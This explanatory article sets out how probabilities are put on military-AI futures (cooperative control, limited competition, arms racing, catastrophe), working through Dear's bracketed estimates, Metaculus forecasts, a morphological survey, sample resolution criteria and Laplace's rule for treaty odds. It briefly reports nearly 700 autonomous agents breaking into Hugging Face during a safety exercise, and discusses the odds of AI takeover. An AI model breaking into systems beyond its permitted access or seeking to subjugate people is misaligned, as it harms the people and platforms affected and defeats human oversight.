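# Scenario Forecasting for Military AI: How Probabilities Are Put on Cooperative Control, Arms Racing and Catastrophe

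## What a probability-weighted scenario study of military AI contains

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and intelligence services. Researchers, think tanks and governments have tried to describe where it may lead over the coming decades, many by setting out several possible futures, called scenarios, side by side. A scenario study is probability-weighted when its authors also give a numerical estimate of how likely each scenario is.

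Military AI includes autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber tools and systems used in nuclear command. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Such weapons predate the debate about them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, cite the acoustic homing torpedoes of the Second World War and the automatic anti-missile guns that dozens of countries have used on warships for years. Decision-support software sorts intelligence, schedules supplies or proposes plans to a commander who still decides. The American military already used such a program for logistics in the first Gulf War. In cyber operations, AI systems look for weaknesses in an adversary's software, or in one's own before others find them. Other uses support the command of nuclear weapons, for instance by giving early warning of a missile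 attack.

Maas and colleagues worry most about the nuclear uses. They argue that drone swarms are not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, because production limits and costs leave them uncompetitive with the weapons of mass destruction that states already own. They also list six ways in which AI in, around or aimed at nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. The cost comparison is some years old and should be rechecked, but the nuclear argument does not depend on it.

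### Three paths and one outcome

Cooperative control is the future in which the main military powers accept limits on military AI, keep to them, and let others check. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes something close to it. The United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty, developers of the most capable systems need a licence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which today inspects nuclear sites, expands to enforce the rules. But the treaty binds companies, and a forecaster of military AI would want to know how it affects armies. In the story, the defence departments of both big powers are using the most secure data centres before anyone signs.

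Under limited competition, rivals build military AI without agreed limits, but their moves do not set off a self-reinforcing race. In one such scenario in *Advanced AI*, technical progress stalls, defence analysts stop expecting a decisive edge, and Washington and Beijing keep funding AI cyber tools as one priority among many.

In the arms racing scenario, rivals speed up military AI development in response to one another, with no effective limits. Here Özcan and colleagues imagine a secret American project that pools the work of the three leading AI companies. China finds out, merges its own companies into a state consortium, and steals the American models. The United States responds with a cyberattack on the Chinese site's power supply.

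Catastrophe is an outcome that any of the three paths can lead to. It means harm above a stated threshold, with military AI among the causes. Maas and colleagues set their threshold at one million deaths, across at least several world regions, within minutes to several years, though they admit that any such threshold is contestable. Separating the outcome from the path affects how scenarios are written. The Centre for Future Generations reports that, when building its scenarios, its team first assumed a state-backed race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts argued for a long, polarised stand-off, and the team eventually wrote both endings.

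### From a scenario to a forecast

A scenario describes something that could happen, while a forecast estimates how likely it is. Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast because a vivid, detailed story feels likely, but authors often choose scenarios for reasons other than likelihood. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report on a workshop with Canadian security officials, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined three uncertainties (how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier) into 30 possible scenarios and kept five. Two of the five feature a superintelligent AI under human control, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely if superintelligence comes soon. They included this outcome because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

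The number in a forecast of this kind is a subjective probability, a figure from 0 to 1 or a percentage that measures how strongly a person or group expects an event, given what they know. For example, a commuter might give her train an 80% chance of being on time, while her neighbour, who has read about a strike, gives it 30%. Their estimates differ because they have different information, not because either has miscalculated.

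A conditional probability is the probability of one event if another has happened. Suppose the same commuter has to change trains, and her first train has a 20% chance of being late. If it is late, she has a 60% chance of missing the connection, and if it is on time, she has a 5% chance. Her overall chance of missing it is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, or 16%.

A complete probability-weighted study of military AI would have the same build. If the three paths exclude one another and between them cover every case, then for a given end year

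P(catastrophe) = P(control) × P(catastrophe | control) + P(limited) × P(catastrophe | limited) + P(racing) × P(catastrophe | racing)

where the upright bar reads "if". That makes six numbers, of which the three for the paths must add up to 1. A reader can disagree with any one of them and see how much the answer moves.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day provides almost no evidence about her calibration. This makes it hard to assess the calibration of someone forecasting military AI in 2050, because there will be only one outcome to compare with the forecast. Forecasters can partly address this problem by making many smaller claims that someone can later judge right or wrong.

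### Dear's nine numbers

Keith Dear's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* partly does that. Dear runs an AI strategy start-up, and he wrote the paper for the 2024 meetings of a defence panel at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. It is about the world in which armed forces will operate between 2035 and 2050. After nine of his claims, Dear gives his own probability in square brackets.

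| Claim, shortened | Dear's probability | Could anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More technological progress by 2035 than in all earlier history | 60% | No. It has a date but no measure of progress |
| AI remains "the servant and not the master" | 95% | Only if it fails spectacularly |
| A "knock-out blow" in war stays out of reach | 90% | Only with a definition of a knock-out blow |
| Developed nations depend less on developing nations than today | 55% | Yes, given a trade measure and a year |
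| Many civil wars go on, with a moral demand for machines to intervene | 90% | The wars, yes; the demand, hardly |
| Nations stop depending on people to create wealth and scale armed forces | 40% | At the extremes, by 2050 |
| AI systems research, invent and build better than people | 70% | Yes, given tests chosen in advance |
| Nations with smart strategies can outperform nations with many citizens | 80% | No. The results would decide which strategy was smart |
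| Self-regulating "cybernetic" bureaucracies are the key to success | 60% | No. It is a claim about causes |

Only two of the nine have their own date; for the rest, the reader has to use the period in the paper's title. Three or four could be judged in 2050 if someone wrote the criteria today. The judgment on the knock-out blow would depend heavily on those criteria. Dear expects insurgents to continue a war even after an army has overrun their state. If that means the victory was not a knock-out, almost no victory would count as one, and the 90% probability against a knock-out blow seems rather low.

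The bracketed probabilities are still useful, and the 40% is the best example. Dear writes that automation, robotics and AI "will have eliminated" the dependence on people, and adds flatly that demography will no longer decide a nation's destiny. Without the 40%, readers would take this for a prediction, but Dear thinks it more likely to be false than true. Elsewhere he gives 55% to something that "seems possible", so readers who went by his wording alone would misjudge which of the two claims he thinks more likely.

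Readers can also use the numbers to test whether the claims fit together. Dear uses "thus" to derive the 80% claim, about smart strategies, from the 70% claim, about machines that out-invent people. Even if nations with smart strategies were certain to be able to outperform populous ones once machines out-invent people, that would account for only 70 of the 80 percentage points. The other 10 must come from the 30% of cases in which machines do not out-invent people, so the claim must hold in at least a third of those cases (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8). That is believable, since plenty of small countries do well now, but Dear's written argument covers only the case in which machines out-invent people.

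Dear gives no probability bracket for AI takeover, which for many readers will be the most important outcome in the paper. Near the end he mentions a "small chance" of AI systems that seek to subjugate humanity, but sets it aside as unlikely. If AI stays the servant with probability 95%, up to 5% remains for futures in which it does not, including those in which it is the master. He does not say how much of that 5% is takeover. AI might also end up as neither servant nor master, and a system could try to subjugate people and fail. The distinction between servant and master is unclear. Even in Dear's *servant* future, people have given a superintelligent machine the job of preventing pandemics, and taking authority away from it in wartime would be too risky to attempt.

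Dear includes events with a probability of 35 to 50% when their impact would be large, so that planners can prepare for them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would use a much lower threshold, arguing that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. Their argument is about the arrival of such systems, but it applies even more strongly to a 5% chance of takeover, because the harm would be greater.

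The paper also gives no numbers for most of what a reader would need to assess the three paths. Dear writes that AI-assisted biological weapons will become the new weapons of mass destruction and that the threat of mutual destruction will bring intense global regulation. This is cooperative control, at least for one class of weapon, and he states it as fact. He thinks it possible that a single nation will reach superintelligence and that no other will ever catch up. He judges that nuclear use, if it comes, will most likely grow out of a miscalculation in a conventional war. None of these forecasts has a probability bracket, so a reader cannot use the paper to fill in the formula above, for racing or anything else.

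### The crowd he prefers to himself

Dear offers his percentages to prompt readers to form their own, and does not ask anyone to rely on his. He writes that the best forecasts come from crowds and from superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Where he could, he took figures from Metaculus, a website that lets anyone forecast and publishes the combined result.

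Dear used three crowd forecasts from 2024. The crowd expected "weak" artificial general intelligence in 2027. Dear describes this as matching the 75th percentile of human ability. The crowd expected an "oracle" that beats people at every cognitive task 21 months later. It expected superintelligence, which also beats people at physical tasks, in 2032, within 4.3 years of the weak version.

The median date for weak general AI on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027 early in 2025, April 2027 by the end of that August, and June 2028 in June 2026. By the autumn of 2026 it was 3 September 2027, close to where it had started. Dear wrote that all three forecasts were moving closer to the present, but the one for weak general AI has not done so steadily. The forecast gap between weak general AI and an oracle barely moved. It was 21.2 months in October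 2025 on Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020).

The forecast wait between weak general AI and superintelligence shrank from 4.3 years (about 52 months) in Dear's paper to 42.2 months in early 2025 and 28.1 months in autumn 2026. Adding the latest figure to the forecast date for weak general AI puts superintelligence at about January 2030, some two years earlier than in Dear's paper. The crowd is very unsure of the wait, and the middle half of its distribution runs from under nine months to almost ten years.

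Crowd forecasts need checking like any others. The autumn 2026 list also has a question on the first general AI system, as distinct from the first "weak" one, and its median was November 2030. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that superintelligence would arrive ten months before general AI. Part of this discrepancy may be an artefact, because medians of skewed distributions do not add up neatly and different people answered each question (about 1,900 on general AI, 357 on the wait for superintelligence). Still, a planner who used both dates in one briefing would be presenting a contradiction.

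Dear also cites a survey of AI experts, but the dates he gives from it are inconsistent. He says the experts see a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, yet he quotes the survey as saying that this is thirteen years earlier than the previous result of 2060, which would make it 2047. The error affects his argument because he uses the 2040 date to place human-level AI in the first five years of his period, and 2047 falls near the end of it.

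The same Metaculus list has a few questions closer to military rivalry, with far fewer forecasters. Ninety-one forecasters put the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project for general AI at February 2028. Ninety-seven gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first such system will belong to a government project. On a third question, 168 put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI at 1%. That last figure is a conditional probability, and it is unusual to forecast because nobody could be rewarded for correctly giving extinction a higher probability. None of these forecasts gives the probability of arms racing or cooperative control.

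### Ratings in words, and scenarios without odds

Many authors describe dangerous AI futures without giving probabilities as Dear does, and some deliberately avoid numbers. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, rates scenarios in words. It rates war that AI causes or worsens "high" for severity and "moderate" for plausibility. It rates the plausibility of a stable worldwide totalitarian regime as "low" and that of a slow decay of civilisation as "high".

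| Format | Example | What a reader learns about war or racing | What anyone could score later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author's own percentages | Dear | No number for a race or a treaty | A few of the nine claims, once someone adds rules |
| Ratings in words | Martin | War: plausibility moderate, severity high | Nothing, until the words have numbers |
| Scenarios without odds | Özcan and colleagues | Two endings to an arms race, one of them a war | No forecast, though the key events have definitions |

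Martin also scores each scenario from 1 to 10, once for how likely it is, given a baseline future he lays out, and once for how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the catastrophe scale, a 10 means certainty. He says the scores come from initial intuition and judgement, and he wants them for deciding what to study next, which only requires a ranking. A 6 for likelihood should therefore not be read as 60%. Researchers in the 2019 survey he builds on were also unsure of their estimates. They rated their confidence in them at a median of 2 out of 7, and gave a median of 20% to "other" scenarios that the survey had not described.

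The Centre for Future Generations considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that lead there. Whether that is the better policy is disputed. Readers cannot infer the likelihoods from the choice of scenarios either, because the team did not select them on likelihood alone. It cut an initial 25 factors to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One of these was a world with powerful, freely downloadable AI models and no large-scale misuse of them, which the team notes it did not remove for being unlikely. The study does include numbers, such as the yearly growth of computing power in each scenario, but they describe what happens within a scenario rather than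 how likely it is.

The Centre defines the events it forecasts, which Dear mostly does not. A multilateral agreement on AI safety counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, set up a binding framework that restricts AI models above some threshold. Escalating rivalry means that the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects, for example with more than 10 billion dollars of investment, to outpace each other towards a decisive strategic advantage. A forecasting site could use the definition of the agreement almost as it stands. The definition of rivalry would need more work, because a referee would have to guess each government's purpose even if the amount invested was clear.

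## Defining futures that can be told apart

A forecaster may add the probabilities of two futures only if the futures cannot both happen. If they can, she counts the overlap twice and has to subtract it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The probabilities of the listed futures add up to 1 only if the list also covers every case. If a likely future is missing, the forecaster ends up assigning its probability to listed futures they consider less likely.

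"Arms race" and "catastrophe" are not mutually exclusive futures, because an arms race is a path and a catastrophe is an outcome it can lead to. Suppose a forecast gives 40% to an arms race, 10% to a catastrophe and 50% to muddling through, but 8 of the 10 points for catastrophe belong to wars that grow out of the race. The chance of a race or a catastrophe is then 40 + 10 − 8 = 42%, so muddling through should have had 58%. The list also hides how much more likely a catastrophe is with a race than without one, which is the comparison a defence ministry would care about most. In this example, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if there is a race (8 out of 40) and about 3% if there is none (2 out of 60).

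### A tree with six ends

A tree with two forks solves this. The first fork divides the future of military AI into cooperative control, limited competition and arms racing. The second divides each of these by whether a catastrophe occurs by the end of 2040. This gives six outcomes, only one of which can happen. The stories in the table are invented, and serve only to show that none of the six is absurd.

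| Path | With a catastrophe by the end of 2040 | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative control | The treaty holds, but a faulty early-warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | Inspectors file dull reports every year |
| Limited competition | A targeting system hits the wrong command post in a regional war, and the war spreads | Armies buy AI much as they buy trucks |
| Arms racing | One side attacks because it fears falling behind for good | A long, expensive stand-off |

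The branches still need numbers, which are a separate job. Before that, the forecaster has to deal with two awkward features of real history.

Rivals might race until 2036 and then sign a treaty, so the forecaster has to fix a date on which to judge the path. That date should be 31 December 2040 or the day before a catastrophe begins, whichever comes first, because a catastrophe could itself change the path. If a nuclear war in 2034 frightened the survivors into strict controls, a referee who looked only at the end of 2040 would record a catastrophe under cooperative control, even though the war led to the controls.

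The three paths also have to cover every possible future. The simplest way to guarantee this is to apply their tests in a fixed order. If a future meets the test for cooperative control, it belongs to that path. If it fails that test but meets the one for arms racing, it counts as a race. Everything else is limited competition, which makes that path something of a catch-all. It would include a world in which AI progress stalls, one in which a single country has no serious rival left, and one with a treaty that nobody can verify. A forecaster who cares about one of these can give it its own branch, but must then estimate another probability.

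### Building futures from combinations

Three paths can be written down by hand, but analysts who want to vary more than one feature of the future often use general morphological analysis, a method that the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many interacting parts. Özcan and colleagues used a version of it to get their 512 combinations. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied it on a much larger scale and combined it with a survey. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence staff. The survey is dated, since the newest AI systems they discuss are from the spring of 2022, but it shows clearly what the method can produce and at what point its numbers can no longer be read as probabilities.

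The analyst first splits the problem into dimensions, each a question about the future. Kilian and colleagues chose 14, including how capable AI becomes, when it arrives, who builds it, how countries compete over it and how strong international governance is. The analyst then lists the possible answers to each question, called conditions. Kilian and colleagues call competition between countries "race dynamics", and its conditions are cooperation, isolation, monopolization by technology companies, and an AI arms race.

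Picking one condition from every dimension gives one complete future. Four of the dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, so the number of futures is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions alongside this total. The total corresponds to 46 conditions, the number in their table of results, but the discrepancy matters little.

Fifteen million futures are too many to read, so the next step is to remove the impossible ones. The analyst checks the conditions two at a time and strikes out any pair that contradicts itself, such as very low AI capability and a sudden leap to superintelligence. This is efficient because the 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across dimensions, and each pair struck out removes many futures. If one condition comes from a dimension with four conditions and the other from a dimension with three, striking out the pair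 removes 1,259,712 futures.

It is hard to tell how many pairs this step removed in the survey. Kilian and colleagues say they kept 1,120 pairs, but only 981 exist. Including the questionnaire's three speculative conditions about superintelligence raises the maximum to 1,119, which would mean the step removed almost nothing. They may have counted some pairs in both directions.

Kilian and colleagues took the scores from their survey, which collected 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how large its impact would be. The respondents were AI researchers, risk analysts and people reached through AI safety forums and conferences. For each pair of conditions, Kilian's team averaged the two likelihoods and, separately, the two impacts. Then they ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group.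 They used four groups and wrote one future for each.

Averaging is a reasonable way to sort pairs into bins, but the result is not the probability that both conditions happen. In the paper's worked example, human-level general AI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies push AI forward quickly against one another, has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair could have at most 0.51, because two conditions together cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two. The gap is small here only because the two ratings are close. An arms race (0.67) with AI no more capable than in 2022 (0.27) would score 0.47, although the probability of both could be at most 0.27.

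The clusters can also mislead planners about military rivalry, because a scenario can be rated unlikely even when one of its conditions is rated likely. The arms race appears in *Emergence*, the future in which a country outside the West develops AI in a sudden leap. Kilian and colleagues rate *Emergence* the least likely of the four futures, but their respondents rated an arms race the most likely of the four race conditions. *Emergence* scores low because of the other conditions grouped with the arms race, above all the fast takeoff and the concentration of AI in a single project.

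### Ratings that add up to more than one

Adding up the survey's average likelihoods within a dimension shows that they are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues often write them as percentages.

| Dimension | Average likelihoods | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline (under 20 years, 20–40, over 40) | 0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43 | 1.51 |
| Diffusion (decentralized, multipolar, centralized) | 0.49 + 0.66 + 0.38 | 1.53 |
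| Transition (slow, moderate, competitive, fast) | 0.33 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.45 | 1.88 |
| Race dynamics (cooperation, isolation, monopolization, arms race) | 0.37 + 0.49 + 0.63 + 0.67 | 2.16 |

The average probabilities sum to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions. International governance has the lowest sum, at 1.36, and race dynamics the highest. The timeline is the clearest case, because advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once. A 66% chance for the middle period would leave 34% for the other two combined, but their averages total 85%.

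The respondents were not at fault, because Kilian and colleagues told them to judge each condition independently and presented the exercise as a ranking. One version of the survey form, *Instructions*, includes a warning that the survey "is not meant for forecasting". It also has two keys for the same five phrases, so "very unlikely" meant 5 to 20% under one key and 0 to 10% under the other. The form also defines the longest timeline as arrival *before* 2040, which is an obvious slip.

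A tempting fix is to divide each rating by the sum of its dimension. For race dynamics that gives

- cooperation 0.37 / 2.16 = 17%
- isolation 0.49 / 2.16 = 23%
- monopolization 0.63 / 2.16 = 29%
- arms race 0.67 / 2.16 = 31%

It would be a mistake to use these percentages as a forecast for military AI, even though they add up to 100%. A forecaster could combine isolation and monopolization into "limited competition" and report 17% for control, 52% for limited competition and 31% for racing, but neither this division nor a more careful one would fix the problem.

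The main problem is that the conditions overlap. Kilian and colleagues define monopolization as companies taking control of AI resources, and an arms race as governments racing for dominance while using the top companies as an arm of military power. Both can easily happen in the same decade. A respondent who is almost certain of both might rate each at 0.95 and the other two conditions at 0.05 each. Rescaling the four ratings to sum to 100% turns her 0.95 for an arms race into 47.5%, half the probability she gave. Correcting this would require knowing how likely she thinks it is that both will happen, and the form had no place to record that.

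The result also depends on how finely the form divides the options. Suppose the form had split the arms race option in two, one for a race between the United States and China and one for a race between other powers, and respondents had given each a hypothetical rating of 0.60. The share for racing would rise from 31% to 1.20 / 2.69, or about 45%, without any change in respondents' views.

The form places the events in an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100 and asks respondents not to treat any date as a cutoff, so dividing the ratings cannot produce probabilities for 2040. It also asks respondents to assume that AI can become radically transformative this century. The cooperation condition is about AI as a global public good, so a respondent could expect it to be met and still expect armies to act independently.

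These problems affect the order of the ratings less than their sizes. In 2022 this group thought an arms race more plausible than cooperation and expected it to have a much larger impact (0.86 against 0.13). The 0.86 is an average rating on a scale of impact on society and security, so it should not be used in the tree as the probability of catastrophe if there is a race.

### Sample resolution criteria

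The survey's conditions were deliberately broad, but a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding later whether an event happened. The sample criteria below fit the tree. All their thresholds are invented, and another forecaster could defend different ones, provided she wrote them down before the outcome was known.

The parties are the United States, China and Russia. Five referees, named in advance, judge the path as of 31 December 2040, or the day before a catastrophe begins if that is sooner. They vote by mid-2043.

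| Future | It counts if | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative control | All three parties have accepted published limits on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command. The limits have been in force for two years, another party or an outside body can check compliance, and no serious breach has gone uncorrected for a year | The texts of the agreements; reports by whoever does the checking |
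| Arms racing | There is no cooperative control. Two of the parties have each raised military AI spending by at least 25% a year after inflation in three of the last five years, and each has publicly given the other's military AI as a reason. No limit the two have agreed covers most of the systems they are spending on | Budgets and official strategies; estimates by an institute named in advance where a government hides its figures |
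| Limited competition | Neither of the above | The same |
| Catastrophe | Linked events that begin by the end of 2040 kill at least one million people within two years, and military AI is among the causes | The median of estimates from UN agencies and peer-reviewed studies; the referees for the cause |

Spending that grows by 25% a year doubles in about three years, which is fast for any army. The threshold of a million deaths comes from Maas and colleagues. Their condition that the harm reach several world regions is left out, because a nuclear war between two neighbours could kill more than a million people in a single region.

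"Among the causes" needs a rule, because by 2040 almost every army will use AI for something, even if only to order spare parts. If the presence of AI were enough, every very large war would count as a military AI catastrophe. Referees should therefore count AI among the causes only when two conditions are met. First, an AI system operated by armed forces or an intelligence service must have picked a target, raised an alarm, recommended an action or carried one out in the chain of events that led to the deaths. Second, it must be more likely than not that fewer than a million people would have died if humans or older software had done that job.

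The definition's wording about who operated the system excludes accidents with AI that no army ran. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a VOA article drawing on a Reuters report, recounts that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. No army ran those agents, so an accident of that kind would fall outside the definition however many people it killed. That exclusion is probably right for a study of military AI, but a government worried about AI in general would want a wider definition.

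### The rules at the end of 2026

One way to test criteria is to apply them as if the resolution date had already arrived. At the end of 2026, cooperative control is the easiest outcome to judge, because the diplomatic record is mostly public.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. At the latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States,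 Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Under the sample criteria, the conference does not count as cooperative control, because two years of drafting limits nothing. Whatever follows in 2028 may not count either. Voluntary guidelines would fail because nobody could check compliance, and a binding protocol with inspections would still leave out nuclear command. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports in *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the existing UN framework. Such a process would avoid the veto, and the criteria accept any forum. But a treaty among 100 willing states would fail the criteria if the United States, China and Russia stayed away. It might still do a lot of good by making some weapons harder to sell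 or to defend in public. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether she is willing to give such a treaty no credit.

The reports from Geneva also show why the criteria should name a source. Anews calls the Swiss president of the conference Thorneycroft, while The News International, in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), calls him Thoeni. That discrepancy is harmless, but ambiguity about the number of supporters is less so. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and 163 had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October that called for negotiations on an instrument. A loosely worded question about "support for a treaty" could resolve at either number.

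There is somewhat more to judge between the United States and China. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). This limits one of the two uses in the sample criteria, but it does not include Russia. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as saying that it would occur "in November 2026". A meeting in October would therefore have satisfied only the American wording.

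When the White House announced the channel, it had no starting date, and neither government had made clear which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 12 November the two governments were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even when finished, the channel would not limit any weapons. It belongs at the other fork of the tree, because a quick phone call might stop an accident from turning into a war, whichever path the two countries are on.

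So the path at the end of 2026 is either arms racing or limited competition, and the news alone cannot settle which, because the criteria measure spending on a country's own military AI. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Washington tightened its curbs on advanced technology days before Trump and Xi met in November, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. These moves show rivalry, but stopping a rival from buying chips is different from spending more on one's own military AI. A referee would need several years of budget figures, and for China and Russia probably an outside estimate that no one has yet commissioned. It would be wise to commission it now, because the spending of 2027 will be hard to reconstruct in 2043.

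Battlefield use raises a similar problem for the catastrophe criterion. Weapons with autonomous functions have caused concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but nobody has blamed military AI for anything close to a million deaths, so the verdict for 2026 is no catastrophe. However, public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Referees investigating a real catastrophe would face the same gap on a much larger scale, and the computers might have been destroyed. The criteria should therefore state what referees are to conclude when records are missing. Otherwise an army could keep a catastrophe from being counted by deleting its logs.

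### A case the criteria leave unclear

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made by SI, and not to let it act on its own in "major military actions". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

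Cooperative control is easy to rule out, because there is no published limit, Russia took no part and nobody can check compliance. Arms racing is harder to judge. Suppose that American and Chinese budgets had grown fast enough and that each government had named the other as the reason. The verdict would then depend on whether a limit the two have *agreed* covers most of the systems they are spending on. If Bessent described a real limit, it covers every military decision that AI makes, and the path is limited competition; if he described a friendly remark over lunch, the path is arms racing. Five honest referees could split three to two over which he described.

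They could also disagree about what the words mean. An officer who studies one target for an hour is involved in the decision, but in some sense so is one who approves a hundred targets in that time because the machine suggested them. Neither government has defined a "major" action, which seems to allow autonomous AI in minor ones.

A forecaster could close most of the gap by counting a limit only if both governments have published it and the published texts define its main terms. The referees would then agree that the Shenzhen understanding fails the test. But rivals sometimes keep to limits that they never write down, because neither wants to be seen making a concession. Under the stricter rule, two countries that were quietly holding back their most dangerous systems would still count as racing.

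## Starting from historical frequencies

Once resolution criteria define each branch of the tree, each branch needs a probability. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often the same kind of event has happened in past cases. For example, someone opening a restaurant can start with the share of new restaurants in her city that survived their first year. Those restaurants are her reference class. She then adjusts the figure up or down for what is different about her own restaurant, such as a cheap lease or a cook who has never run a kitchen.

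With military AI, counting cases is usually quick, and most of the argument is about which cases to count. Forecasters could compare a treaty on autonomous weapons with all weapons treaties, with only those between nuclear rivals, or with earlier efforts in the same UN forum. None of these comparisons fits perfectly, so forecasters should try more than one and see how much the answers differ.

### When the count is zero

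UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The observed frequency of a treaty is zero, but a forecast of 0% would mean that a treaty is impossible, and a few years without one are too little evidence for that. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases.

Suppose the event has the same unknown probability p every year, and that one year's result does not affect the next. The chance of n years in a row without the event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Laplace's starting assumption was that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaging over all those values gives the chance of n quiet years before anyone has looked at the record:

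∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 quiet years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next year is quiet if the last n were, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the event happens next year is whatever remains:

P(event next year) = 1/(n + 2)

If the event has happened in k of the n years, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). It works as if the forecaster had seen two extra years, one with the event and one without.

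Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, preferred a starting assumption that gives more weight than Laplace's to values of p near 0 and 1. (Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).) This adds half an event and half a quiet year to the record, so the formula becomes (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). If nothing has happened yet, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure. Mathematics alone cannot settle which is better, but Jeffreys' version seems more natural for treaties and nuclear wars, since few people would start out thinking that a 90% yearly chance is as plausible as a 1% chance.

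At the end of 2025 the talks had gone 12 years without a treaty, which gives a 7.1% chance of one the following year under Laplace's rule and 3.8% under Jeffreys'. The 2026 conference did not produce one either, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). With 13 years and no treaty, the figures for 2027 fall to 6.7% and 3.6%. Max Tegmark, a campaigner and AI researcher whom AP quotes, counts 14 years of talks, which would give 6.3% and 3.3%, so the different count barely changes the estimates.

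Under the criteria for cooperative control, the limits must have been in force for two years by the end of 2040, so they have to start by the end of 2038. Laplace's assumptions put the chance of 12 more years without a treaty, from 2027 to 2038, at (13 + 1)/(13 + 12 + 1), or 54%, which leaves 46% for at least one treaty. Jeffreys' assumptions give 28% for at least one treaty. Multiplying the annual chance of 6.7% by 12 gives 80%, which is too high because every further year without a treaty would be a reason to lower the estimate, and because the multiplication counts futures with several treaties more than once.

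These figures depend only on the number of years. Because the experts' new mandate runs until 2028, a treaty in 2027 is much less likely than 6.7%, and one in 2028 or 2029 may be more likely than the rule implies.

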